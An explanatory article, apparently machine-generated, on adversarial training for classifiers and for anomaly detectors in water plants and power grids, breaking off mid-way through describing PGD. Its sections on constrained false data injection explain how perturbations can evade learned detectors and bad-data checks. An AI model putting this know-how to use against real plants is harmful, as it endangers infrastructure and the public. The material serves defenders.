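# Adversarial training against perturbation attacks, from image classifiers to water systems and power grids

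## What a perturbation attack is, and which models in plants and grids face it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more resistant to inputs altered to cause errors. A search program looks for small input changes that make errors more likely, and the model then trains on the changed inputs, labelled with the correct answers. Computer scientists developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s. Engineers have since tried it on models that monitor physical equipment, such as water-treatment plants and power grids, where a wrong answer can flood a tank or disconnect a healthy line.

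Adversarial training defends against perturbation attacks. An attacker takes a genuine input x and adds a small change, the perturbation δ, chosen so that the model gets x + δ wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that labels one photograph "panda" but gives a different, wrong label to a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first.

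### Loss, gradient and the directed change

A classifier takes a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. The numbers are pixel brightnesses for a photograph, and flows, levels and valve positions for a pumping station.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the model's scores are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) defines as minus the logarithm of the score for the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that score is 0.9 and rises to about 2.3 when the score drops to 0.1.

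The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes with each number it depends on. Software computes it by running the network forward to get the loss, then working backward through the network to calculate how each number affects it. In ordinary training, the software takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters (its internal weights) and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel or sensor reading would increase the model's error.

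A simple case shows why such a change can be tiny and still work. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a model whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the attacker may move each input by at most ε, the worst attack moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The effects add up, and the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effects of random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so the expected shift is zero and its typical size grows only with the square root of n. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so with weights of equal size the attack shifts the score about 28 times as far as random changes typically do.

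A similar ratio holds for many neural networks, although they are not weighted sums. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that if the boundary between two labels does not curve too sharply, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) measured the gap on handwritten digits, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel made two small networks wrong on every image. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4 to 5% of images.

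Why deep networks behave this way is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the networks' largely linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the network's response bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. This counts against linearity as a full explanation, but the measured gap between directed and random changes does not depend on that explanation.

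### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data, or sometimes the model itself, during training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses this division in its taxonomy of attacks and lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion. Adversarial training assumes that the training data is sound, so a plant that retrains its detector on its own logs needs another safeguard against an intruder who can write to those logs.

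Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure and parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Researchers test against white-box attacks mainly because these are the worst case.

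Studies often assume an attacker who knows some parts of a system fully and others only partly. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) assumes an insider at a water plant who knows the neural-network detector completely but can only see whether data pass or fail the plant's separate rule checks. Full knowledge seems a more demanding assumption in power grids. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the list of inputs to a grid model may be confidential, and that the readings come from meters scattered over a wide area.

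Secrecy offers limited protection, however, because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and send them to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between two digit-recognition networks. Examples made for the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% on the smaller one, while examples made for the smaller caused 6.6% on the larger.

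NIST traces deliberate attacks on spam filters to 2004, and credits Battista Biggio's group and Szegedy's with independently discovering, in 2013, how to use gradients to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks were vulnerable, coined the term "adversarial examples" and mixed such examples into training with some benefit, but their search was too slow for routine use. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical by replacing the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Adversarial training cut a digit network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the goal precisely as finding the parameters with the lowest loss under the worst perturbation in an explicitly stated set. They searched for that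 perturbation in many small steps, by projected gradient descent (PGD). Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% under transferred attacks.

### False data injection

Researchers were studying attacks on plants and grids before neural networks entered the field. The central idea in that research is false data injection, in which an attacker replaces genuine sensor readings with false ones on their way to a controller, a protective relay or a control centre. Neither the attacker nor the target needs to use machine learning. For example, a controller that receives a false tank level will operate its pumps and valves based on that level.

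When a system has a learned detector, an attacker's false readings must look normal to the detector and still produce the physical effect. Jia and colleagues treat these requirements separately. Their attacker first falsifies readings to disturb the process, then adds a perturbation to hide the disturbance. The attack counts as a success only if the physical effect survives the perturbation. An attack on an image classifier usually needs only to produce a wrong label.

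### Detectors in water plants

Much of the water research uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant in Singapore that produces about five gallons of drinking water a minute. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) describes six treatment stages, each with a programmable controller that reads sensors and sends commands to pumps and valves, and a central log that records everything. The public data cover seven days of normal running and four days with 36 staged attacks.

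A detector typically reads 25 sensors and 26 pumps and valves. Jia and colleagues print a sample of the log in which the inlet valve is open, water is flowing in, and the level in the first tank rises from 523.9 to 524.2 millimetres in two seconds. Their detector is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, which predicts the plant's next state from its recent ones. A second routine adds up the differences between prediction and reading and raises an alarm when the sum grows too large. Inoue and colleagues' detector instead estimates how probable each new log entry is. Both detectors learn from normal operation alone, so they can be trained without examples of attacks.

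The consequences of a missed attack depend on the sensor. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a false reading from the first tank's level sensor. The tank has run low but appears to hold enough water, so the controller keeps a pump running. No water reaches the pump, and it may overheat unless it has a mechanical cut-off. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that a falsely low reading can make a tank overflow, because a pump may start filling it when it is already full. Other attacks on the plant could burst pipes or mix chemicals unsafely.

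A false alarm does not directly change the flow of water, but it leads to an inspection or a needless shutdown. An attacker who can cause false alarms at will can also teach operators to ignore the detector. Most plants of this kind also have rule checkers, which are fixed tests written by engineers, and a perturbation that gets past the neural network may still break one of their rules. For example, one SWaT rule requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the first tank's level falling to 500 millimetres.

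### Models in power grids

Grid operators and researchers use learned models for more varied jobs. Fault and event classifiers use voltages and currents measured around the network to detect events, identify their type and sometimes locate them. If an attacker hides a short circuit from such a model, damaged equipment may stay live for longer or the repair crew may go to the wrong place. A false event can lead operators to disconnect working equipment.

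Protective relays act faster and without waiting for an operator. Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, study the line current differential relay, which protects a transmission line by comparing the currents at its two ends. The local current i₁ and the remote current i₂ are each measured as flowing into the line. On a healthy line, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other, so i₁ + i₂ is close to zero. A fault inside the line breaks this balance, and the relay trips, disconnecting the line, when |i₁ + i₂| reaches a threshold that rises with |i₁| + |i₂|.

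A false value of i₂ breaks the balance just as a fault would. The learned detector that Saber and colleagues study therefore runs only once the relay is about to trip, and decides whether the readings show a real fault or false data. Both kinds of mistake are serious:

- If the detector takes false data for a fault, the relay disconnects a healthy line. The line's power shifts to its neighbours, and in a stressed grid this can start a cascade of failures.
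- If it takes a fault for false data, it blocks the trip, and fault current keeps flowing until some backup protection acts.

An article on cyber immune line current differential relays says an attacker might also seek to mask a real fault or cause sympathetic tripping, where a relay disconnects its own healthy line in response to trouble elsewhere. Saber and colleagues cite the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut power to more than 230,000 customers, to show that attackers do reach grid equipment. But that attack was an intrusion into control systems, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used a perturbation attack on a working relay.

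Grid control centres use state estimation to work out the voltages that best fit all the meter readings, which are noisy and sometimes faulty. A conventional check called bad-data detection then looks for readings that disagree with the estimate. False readings that agree with one another can escape this check because they leave little disagreement to find. In a test reported in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the check flagged only 1 to 5% of attacks generated by neural networks, about as often as it flagged genuine data. Learned detectors can catch false data that this check misses, but Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) stress in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that these detectors are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack. If an attack is missed, operators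 dispatch power using incorrect estimates, while a false alarm may lead them to discard good readings. Some estimators are also neural networks. Perturbing their inputs shifts the estimated voltages directly, and the loss measures the size of the numerical error instead of a wrong label.

Voltage controllers act on the grid instead of raising alarms. Some learn by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning) how to set equipment that raises or lowers local voltage, such as smart inverters, which connect solar panels or batteries to the grid. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) notes that smart inverters depend on data exchanged with other devices, so false data can make them act wrongly. The resulting voltage may be high enough to damage equipment or too low for it to run properly. Other learned controllers decide when to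 cut off customers to stop a voltage collapse, and an attack could make them cut off customers needlessly or fail to act in time.

### Why sensor readings are not pixels

Almost all the basic theory was developed for images, and some of it carries over poorly to plants and grids. Zhang and colleagues compare images with grid readings. In an image, every pixel means the same thing and has the same fixed range, and a scene can change completely from one frame to the next. Grid readings have different units, their normal ranges move with demand and season, and many of them change slowly because heavy machinery has inertia. They also depend on each other through physical laws. The currents meeting at a junction must balance, and the level in a water tank must follow from what flows in and out. An attacker can change one pixel without contradicting the rest of the image, but changing one power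 reading may be enough to expose the attack.

The advantage of a directed perturbation over random noise also grows with the number of inputs. By the √d rule, the advantage is about 28-fold for a digit image with 784 pixels and about 7-fold for a single SWaT state with 51 values. This is only a rough guide, since detectors usually read many successive states at once and some of the 51 values are on/off settings that an attacker cannot change only slightly.

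Finally, some readings travel over less secure links than others. A differential relay receives local current readings through copper wires from nearby equipment, but remote ones come over radio or fibre, through routers and other devices that an intruder might control. Saber and colleagues therefore let their attacker change only the remote readings. Jia and colleagues give their attacker access to the traffic between the water plant's sensors and its controllers, which includes nearly everything the detector reads.

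## Deciding which perturbations to train against

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of change that the search tries during training. The defender must therefore begin by defining the perturbation set Δ, which contains every change δ that the defender assumes an attacker can make to an input. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

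where f_θ is the model, y the correct label and L the loss. The search, the training and the final test all take Δ as given.

Adversarial training can lose most of its benefit when an attack uses a different kind of perturbation from the one trained against. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against small changes to every pixel. It classified 50.7% of images correctly under attacks of that kind, but only 16.0% under attacks that could concentrate a limited total change on a few pixels.

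### Four measures of size

Most perturbation sets limit the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. For example, if three sensors' readings share a scale and δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the first reading rises by 0.3, the second falls by 0.4 and the third stays the same.

| Measure | How to compute it | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) | Another change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4, −0.4) |
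| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | (0, 0.7, 0) |
| ℓ0 | number of readings changed | 2 | (0, 50, −90) |

An ℓ∞ limit suits an attacker who can change every reading slightly, and an ℓ0 limit suits one who fully controls a few sensors. Gradient searches handle ℓ0 badly because it counts the changed values, and a count moves only in whole steps. Maini and colleagues use ℓ1 instead. If every value lies between 0 and 1, replacing k values changes the input by at most k in ℓ1 distance, so an ℓ1 set of radius k includes every such change. The same substitution works for sensors only after the defender scales each reading to that range.

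An ℓ1 limit restricts the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) therefore combine a total budget with a cap on each single change and a requirement that x + δ stay in the valid range. They tested 18 combinations of attack and ordinary image classifier. Caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, so most of these attacks did not need large changes to single values. Results varied more for adversarially trained classifiers.

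### From 8/255 to sensor units

Image files usually store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attack change each number by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *S2O* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at this budget and at budgets of 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attack change every number by about one step, or switch 12 of them from zero to full brightness.

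The usual justification for 8/255 is that a person would barely notice the change. This is only a rough guide even for images because, as Shirian and colleagues point out, closeness in one of these measures is not the same as looking alike. The justification doesn't apply to sensors, where the noise in each reading, the plant's own checks and the physics of the process limit an attacker.

Suppose a level sensor spans 1,000 millimetres with noise of about 1 millimetre, and a pressure sensor spans 200 kilopascals with noise of about 2. A perturbation budget of 3% of each range lets an attacker shift the level reading by 30 millimetres and the pressure reading by 6 kilopascals. The level change is 30 times the noise and would stand out on an operator's chart, while the pressure change is only three times the noise and might go unnoticed. A budget of three times the noise on each channel allows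 changes of 3 millimetres and 6 kilopascals, which are about equally hard to spot. The defender can then raise a channel's budget if the other checks on it are loose, or if only a larger change could do damage.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) writes sets of non-uniform perturbations as ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and Ω is a matrix that weights it. If Ω is diagonal, channel i gets its own budget of ε/Ωᵢᵢ. Setting Ωᵢᵢ to 1/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the channel's noise, makes that budget εσᵢ.

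A full matrix can also account for channels that move together. The paper's main choice is to limit √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary together. For two flow meters on the same pipe, raising both readings by the same amount would add little to this quantity, while raising only one would add a lot.

They compared these sets with a single uniform ε on malware, credit and spam data, keeping the average perturbation size about equal. A detector of malicious PDF files trained with the covariance version resisted 92.9% of attacks, compared with 87.4% for uniform training and 11.1% for ordinary training. A spam detector's success against one FGSM attack rose from 40% to 81% at an average training perturbation of 1. None of the data came from physical equipment, but plant readings also have mixed units and strong correlations, so the argument for unequal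 budgets should apply to them too.

### Keeping the label true

Adversarial training keeps the original label on the changed input, so that label must still be correct after the change. Limiting training to small changes usually ensures this for photographs, but in sensor data a difference of a few units can separate one physical event from another, so even a small change may make the label wrong.

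In SWaT, for example, the first tank's inlet valve should open within 12 seconds of the level falling below 500 millimetres. Suppose a series of normal log entries shows the level at 504 millimetres and the valve shut. A perturbation of −6 millimetres changes the level to 498 but leaves the valve shut. If this lasts longer than 12 seconds, the readings indicate a stuck valve or an attack, and a detector trained to classify them as normal will miss the real event.

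Perturbing the training records may produce the same input with two different labels, and the model must then get one of them wrong. As a first check, the defender can measure the distance from each record to the nearest record with a different label. If the perturbation limit ε is less than half the smallest of these distances, perturbed records with different labels cannot coincide.

Perturbing a record of an attack can also make its label wrong. Suppose a detector's training data include a reading labelled "attack" that equals z + a, where z is the honest reading and a is the false data. The search then adds a perturbation v to make the attack harder to detect. If v cancels a, the result is the honest reading z, still labelled "attack". The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) therefore says that a perturbation in a power system should not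 greatly alter the physical impact of the attack it hides. A defender can apply this by discarding any perturbed record whose false data would no longer do harm.

The defender must also decide which classes to perturb. Erdemir and colleagues perturb only the malicious class, since a spammer has no reason to make legitimate messages look like spam. A detector inside a protective relay needs perturbed examples of both classes, because an attacker may want to cause a needless trip or block a necessary one.

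### Reach, range and balance

Attackers on plants and grids face limits that a norm bound does not capture. The simplest is that δᵢ must be zero on every channel the attacker cannot alter, such as the local current at a line differential relay. Altered readings must also stay within the range their sensors can output, and a valve reported only as open or shut cannot be reported as 3% open.

Balance equations link the channels. Suppose meter 1 measures the current flowing into a junction and meters 2 and 3 measure the currents flowing out. The readings must satisfy m₁ = m₂ + m₃, so a perturbation keeps the balance only if δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃. For example, (0.1, 0.1, 0) keeps the balance, but (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) breaks it. An attacker who can reach only meter 1 can't change its reading without breaking the balance, except by an amount the system tolerates as noise.

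Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, give a fuller list for a simulated grid with 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. They used it to generate attacks on a state estimator that they had trained only on clean data, but it could equally define a perturbation set:

- The attacker can change readings only inside one connected zone.
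- At each bus, the mismatch between the reported powers and those implied by the voltages must stay below 95% of the largest mismatch seen in normal operation.
- The zone's total power must stay within about 0.1% of its original value, and the flow from its edge to the rest of the grid must stay close to its original value.
- Buses that neither supply nor consume power must still read zero, and voltages and angles must stay within operating limits.

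### Two meters on one line

A small example shows how much these constraints can remove. State estimation treats the readings as z = Hx + noise, where x is the unknown state and the matrix H describes the network. Put one meter at each end of a line that carries power x without losses. The first meter reads the power entering the line as +x, and the second reads the power leaving it as −x, so H = (1, −1)ᵀ. The least-squares estimate is

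x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz = (z₁ − z₂)/2.

The residuals z − Hx̂, the differences between the readings and the values the estimate predicts, both equal (z₁ + z₂)/2. A bad-data test raises an alarm when the residuals are too large.

| Readings | Largest change | Estimate | Each residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the true values | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.1, −0.9) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (1.1, −1) | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
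| (1.1, −1.1) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

All three pairs of false readings lie in the ℓ∞ set with ε = 0.1. The readings (1.1, −0.9) leave the estimate unchanged and produce residuals that the test can detect. The readings (1.1, −1.1) shift the estimate by the full 0.1 and produce no residual. An attacker who can reach only the first meter shifts the estimate by half as much and leaves a residual of 0.05.

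On a graph of the two changes, the ℓ∞ set is a square, and the perturbations that leave no residual lie along one of its diagonals. If the test tolerates residuals up to 0.01, about 19% of the square's area passes. The test would flag the other 81%, so much of the training on an unconstrained ℓ∞ set prepares the model for attacks that could not work.

The readings in this example can also have two correct labels. Untampered meters would read (1.1, −1.1) if the line carried 1.1, so a model that receives only these two readings cannot tell whether the true value is 1 or 1.1. Training it to answer 1 would make it wrong whenever the true value was 1.1. Adversarial training can help here only if the model has other evidence, such as a third meter that the attacker cannot reach or a record of the last few minutes. The most useful perturbations for training therefore satisfy the equations that the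 existing checks enforce but conflict with something else in the input.

### Constrained perturbations in a grid and a water plant

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) was an early general statement of this idea for power grids and water plants. Its attacker controls some sensors and can neither read nor change the others. The attack is black-box and uses a substitute model trained on similar data. The false readings must be ready within one sampling period and satisfy the system's linear equations and inequalities. If the equations are Φm = constant, where m holds the readings the attacker controls, the perturbation δ must satisfy Φδ = 0.

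In state estimation, false data a leaves the residuals unchanged exactly when Ba = 0, where B = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ − I and I is the identity matrix. In the two-meter example, every entry of B is −½, so the condition becomes a₁ + a₂ = 0, which is the diagonal of the square.

Their grid case used a simulated 39-bus network and a false-data detector that took 46 line flows as input and was 98.3% accurate before the attacks. The attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 meters. The constrained attacks cut the detection rate to zero when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and all the readings, and to between 4% and 28% when the attacker had full knowledge of neither.

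The water case used SWaT's seven flow meters, with inequality constraints such as one meter never reading more than another upstream of it. Against the least informed attacker, the detector's accuracy fell from 97.2% to between 1% and 2%. The constraints did reduce the amount of false data, since unconstrained attacks changed the readings by 2.9 to 4.3 in ℓ2 norm and the least informed constrained attacker changed them by only 0.3 to 0.4. Controlling more meters did not reliably help the attacker, because it also meant satisfying more constraints.

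These figures show that physical constraints alone do not make a learned detector safe, but the water result is weaker evidence than it looks. The "anomalies" were normal readings with random noise added, so the detector had never learned to recognise SWaT's staged attacks. Li and colleagues also tested no defence and left adversarial retraining to future work.

Writing out every equation by hand is hard for a large plant. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) allow nonlinear constraints and also estimate linear ones from data. They look for weights c that make the weighted sum cᵀx close to zero on normal records. On SWaT, this sum averaged about 0.01 for normal records and 0.17 for anomalous ones, so the learned relation reflects a real regularity in the plant's behavior.

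An attack then counted as successful only if it kept to the constraint. Ordinary PGD succeeded on about a third of SWaT samples and 1% of samples from WADI, a test plant for water distribution. A search that accounted for the constraint succeeded on about 90% of SWaT samples and about 25% of WADI samples. A defender who tests only with ordinary PGD could therefore badly overestimate the safety of such a model.

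Training on impossible inputs can still help. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this in three fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). For detectors of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers), every PGD example broke the rules of real network data. Yet training on those examples raised accuracy under realistic attacks to 100% on all three botnet datasets, matching the results of training on realistic examples.

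Training on unrealistic examples worked less well for film reviews and malware detection. On film reviews, it raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on realistic examples raised it to 17.7%. In malware detection, unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit. The paper's explanation is that unrealistic examples help when they push inputs in roughly the same direction, and about as far, as realistic attacks do.

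They considered unrealistic examples because realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate. The high figure comes from malware, where each example must be a working program. Examples that satisfy linear balance equations take much less time to generate. Li and colleagues report that, for fully informed attackers, constrained examples took about four to eight times as long as unconstrained ones, but all took less than a tenth of a second. If the linear equations for a plant or grid are known, it therefore makes sense to build them into the perturbation set from the start.

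### Training against several norms at once

If a defender can't rule out either small changes to many sensors or large changes to a few, the perturbation set can be a union, for example of an ℓ∞ set and an ℓ1 set. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two ways to train on such a union. Both search separately for a high-loss perturbation of each type. The "max" method then trains on the one with the highest loss, and the "avg" method trains on all of them. The compute needed for either method grows in proportion to the number of types.

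Training against several types of attack usually lowers accuracy too. Their combined models typically made errors on another 5 to 10% of inputs, compared with models trained and tested on one type of attack. They also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable, using a simple task with one strong input, which usually equals the correct label of +1 or −1, and d weak inputs, each only slightly correlated with that label.

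A classifier that relies on the strong input resists small ℓ∞ changes, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip that input from +1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak inputs barely reacts to the same ℓ1 budget, because their sum is of order √d, but a tiny ℓ∞ shift to all of them reverses the sum. No classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks. A plant detector could face a similar conflict if it had to rely on either one decisive level sensor or dozens of weakly informative readings.

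Maini and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy by merging the searches. At each step, their method tries one move per norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This produces a single perturbation per input, although each step evaluates several candidates. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of images classified correctly. The last column gives union accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

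| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Merged search | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The merged search tripled union accuracy compared with ℓ∞ training alone, and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by less than three points. Testing on a single norm still hides weakness to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and found that their robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞ alone.

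Recent methods try to reduce the computation or the conflict between norms. The training procedure in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) picks one norm for each batch of training examples, so each batch needs only one search. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) avoid making one set of parameters resist every perturbation. They train one model against ℓ1 and another against ℓ∞, then build a series of intermediate models between them. Parts of these models become "experts", and a small routing network chooses among them for each input. Union accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier method they tested on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points higher on ImageNet-100, two sets of photographs with 100 classes each. Those are modest gains for a more complicated model, so a plant operator would do better to establish first whether a real attacker could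 make both kinds of change.

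## Generating the perturbed inputs by maximising the loss

Once the defender has chosen a perturbation set Δ, training needs a way to find the worst perturbation in it for each input. The training objective, given earlier, is

min over θ of the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most for one input. The outer minimisation searches for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on inputs perturbed this way. The worst δ depends on θ, so the search for δ has to start again whenever θ changes.

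Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, the study of decisions that work even in the worst case within a stated set. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onward. It appeals for security because a low enough worst-case loss guarantees a correct answer. When a classifier predicts the wrong label, the correct label's score is at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the highest loss over Δ is below 0.693 for some input, no allowed perturbation can make the model wrong on that input.

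The guarantee holds only if the search finds the true maximum, though. Gradient searches on a deep network may miss it, so the highest loss they find is only a lower bound on the worst case.

Random perturbations are a poor substitute for perturbations chosen to maximise the loss. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images in which every pixel was randomly moved up or down by ε. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% after ordinary training.

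### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method comes from treating the loss as a straight line near x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε whatever the others do, so the search can maximise each term separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. In short,

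δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. The whole computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper on stronger attacks, stresses that FGSM's designers built it to be fast and not to find the best perturbation.

### A linear example

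For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) predicts +1 when its score w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Its logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The input x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has the correct label y = +1. Its score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and its loss is 0.371.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.310 × w, or (−0.620, 0.310, −0.155). With ε = 0.3, FGSM therefore gives δ = (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), and the perturbed input is (0.1, 0.5, 0.1). The score falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, from 0.8 to −0.25. The loss rises to 0.826, and the classifier predicts the wrong label. Of the eight ways to move each input up or down by 0.3, only this one changes the prediction.

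In this example, a single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation exactly. Raising the second input, lowering the first and lowering the third each reduce the score at a constant rate, wherever the search starts. The loss always rises as the score falls, so the worst perturbation moves every input in the harmful direction as far as the limit allows. The straight-line approximation predicts the wrong loss, 0.697, but this doesn't affect the perturbation because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic classifier, for which it is also exact, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

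The best step depends on how the defender measures size. Maini and colleagues define the steepest step for a norm as the one that raises the straight-line estimate most among all steps of a given length in that norm. With a length of 0.3, the example gives:

| Limit | Worst perturbation | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | −0.25 | 0.826 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.262, 0.131, −0.065) | 0.11 | 0.638 |
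| ℓ1 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.598 |

The ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, while the ℓ1 step spends the whole budget on the input with the largest weight.

### Why one step fails on a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes. Suppose the loss depends on one sensor's perturbation as 2 + 2δ − 10δ². At δ = 0 the loss is 2 and rising, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 steps past the peak of 2.1 at δ = 0.1 and lands at δ = 0.3, where the loss is only 1.7. Steps of 0.05 would have reached the peak and stopped there.

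Training on such poor perturbations can leave a model with no real protection. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network for CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images each version classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
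| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the narrow set of patterns FGSM produces. A defender who tested it only with FGSM would have reported 95% robust accuracy for a model that failed on every image under a longer search. FGSM is less risky at small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

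### Projected gradient descent

PGD replaces the single jump with a series of smaller ones. The name is slightly misleading, because the search climbs the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start from a random δ in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every input by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
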